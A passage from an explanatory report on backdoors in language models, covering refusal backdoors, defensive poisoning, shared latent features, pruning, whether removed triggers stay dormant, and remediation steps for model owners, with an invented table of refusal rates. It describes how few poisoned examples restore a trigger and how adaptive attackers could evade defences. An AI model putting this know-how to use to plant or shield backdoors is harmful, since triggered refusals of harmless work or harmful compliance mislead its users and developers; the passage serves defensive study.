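The differences in Qwen3 8B were in the same direction but mostly small. A shared mechanism could explain them, but so could the training examples, because the poisoned refusals came from just five templates while the rude replies varied with the question, and a model may learn a stock reply more firmly. Defensive poisoning removed both kinds of backdoor almost completely, so refusal backdoors are not always hard to remove.

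Feature 25828 seems to act like a general switch into whatever behaviour the attacker trained, which is how the researchers interpret the shared features. Suppressing it stopped unwanted refusals in one model and reduced a backdoor's harmful compliance by 89% in another. If the feature simply produced refusals, suppressing it should have increased harmful compliance.

If a backdoor uses the model's normal refusal components, removing it could make the model answer requests it ought to decline. For example, suppose a neuron that helps the model refuse has an activation of 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The neuron-selection rule takes the mean, 2, as its normal value. A refusal backdoor raises the activation to 4 on harmless requests that contain the trigger, an increase of 100%. The rule would select this neuron and nearly switch it off, although it works as the developers intended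 on harmful requests. Comparing the triggered value with only the harmful average would not select the neuron, since both are 4.

A defender can only detect this damage by testing both kinds of request. In this invented example, two remedies remove the same refusal backdoor:

| Test requests | Refused before | Refused after remedy A | Refused after remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with trigger | 90% | 3% | 3% |
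| Harmless, without trigger | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmful, without trigger | 95% | 94% | 60% |

The two remedies look equally good when judged by attack success rate and accuracy on harmless requests, but Remedy B has also removed more than a third of the refusals the developer wanted. The main evaluations of defensive poisoning and of the shared features measure refusals of harmless requests and general ability, so they can't rule out this kind of damage.

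### Dormant or gone

A low attack success rate means that the trigger now rarely produces its payload on the test prompts. The model may still recognise the trigger, and some measurements suggest that it does. After defensive poisoning, average attention to the rare-token trigger fell from 0.37 to 0.28 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.48 to 0.43 in Qwen3 8B, so most of it remained. Without the figure for a clean model, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining attention is the normal response to an odd token.

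The pruned models provide similar evidence. They refused most triggered harmful requests, but Li and colleagues found that the activations for these requests still followed a separate path in the middle layers. The models apparently still processed the requests differently, even though the difference usually no longer affected the reply.

Researchers could test whether a trigger has really been removed by counting how many poisoned examples it takes to restore it. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, about 30 poisoned examples were enough to make a trigger work roughly 80% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. If a repaired model needed only five to reach the same rate, it would have kept much of what it had learned about the trigger. If it needed as many as a model that had never seen the trigger, the backdoor would be gone for practical purposes. The result matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune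 a repaired model again, because later training could partly undo the repair.

A defence may also fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their findings to design backdoors that survive the removal of others, and *Shared Latent Structures* calls for tests against attackers who adapt. Success against existing backdoors is therefore only weak evidence that a defence will work against future ones.

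### What a model's owner could do

Replacing the model is the first option to consider, because the owner then doesn't have to determine whether a repair worked. Raghuram and colleagues point out that a defender who has a model known to be clean can use that one instead. An owner who did the fine-tuning and still has the data can search it for suspicious examples, delete them and train again from the original model.

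If neither is possible, the next step is to look for the trigger by running the model or examining its weights. Removal is far easier once the trigger is known, because the owner can train the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal replies. For a refusal backdoor, these prompts should include both harmless requests paired with answers and harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger without learning to refuse less.

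If the search for the trigger finds nothing, the owner can fine-tune the model on clean examples that are as varied and as close to the suspected source of the poison as possible. An owner who expects to fine-tune on untrusted data later could add defensive poisoning to that training. Pruning is an option for a trigger that switches refusal off, because its search may find a substitute trigger that works even when the original is unknown. Pruning has not been tested on backdoors that cause refusals.

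After any of these steps, the owner should repeat the tests on new prompts, with any known trigger and its variants, and on the kind of text where the attacker may have planted it. The tests should also cover harmful requests without a trigger and harmless requests that sound harmful. If the trigger still works, or the model no longer refuses requests it should, the owner should return to an earlier copy of the model and try another remedy.
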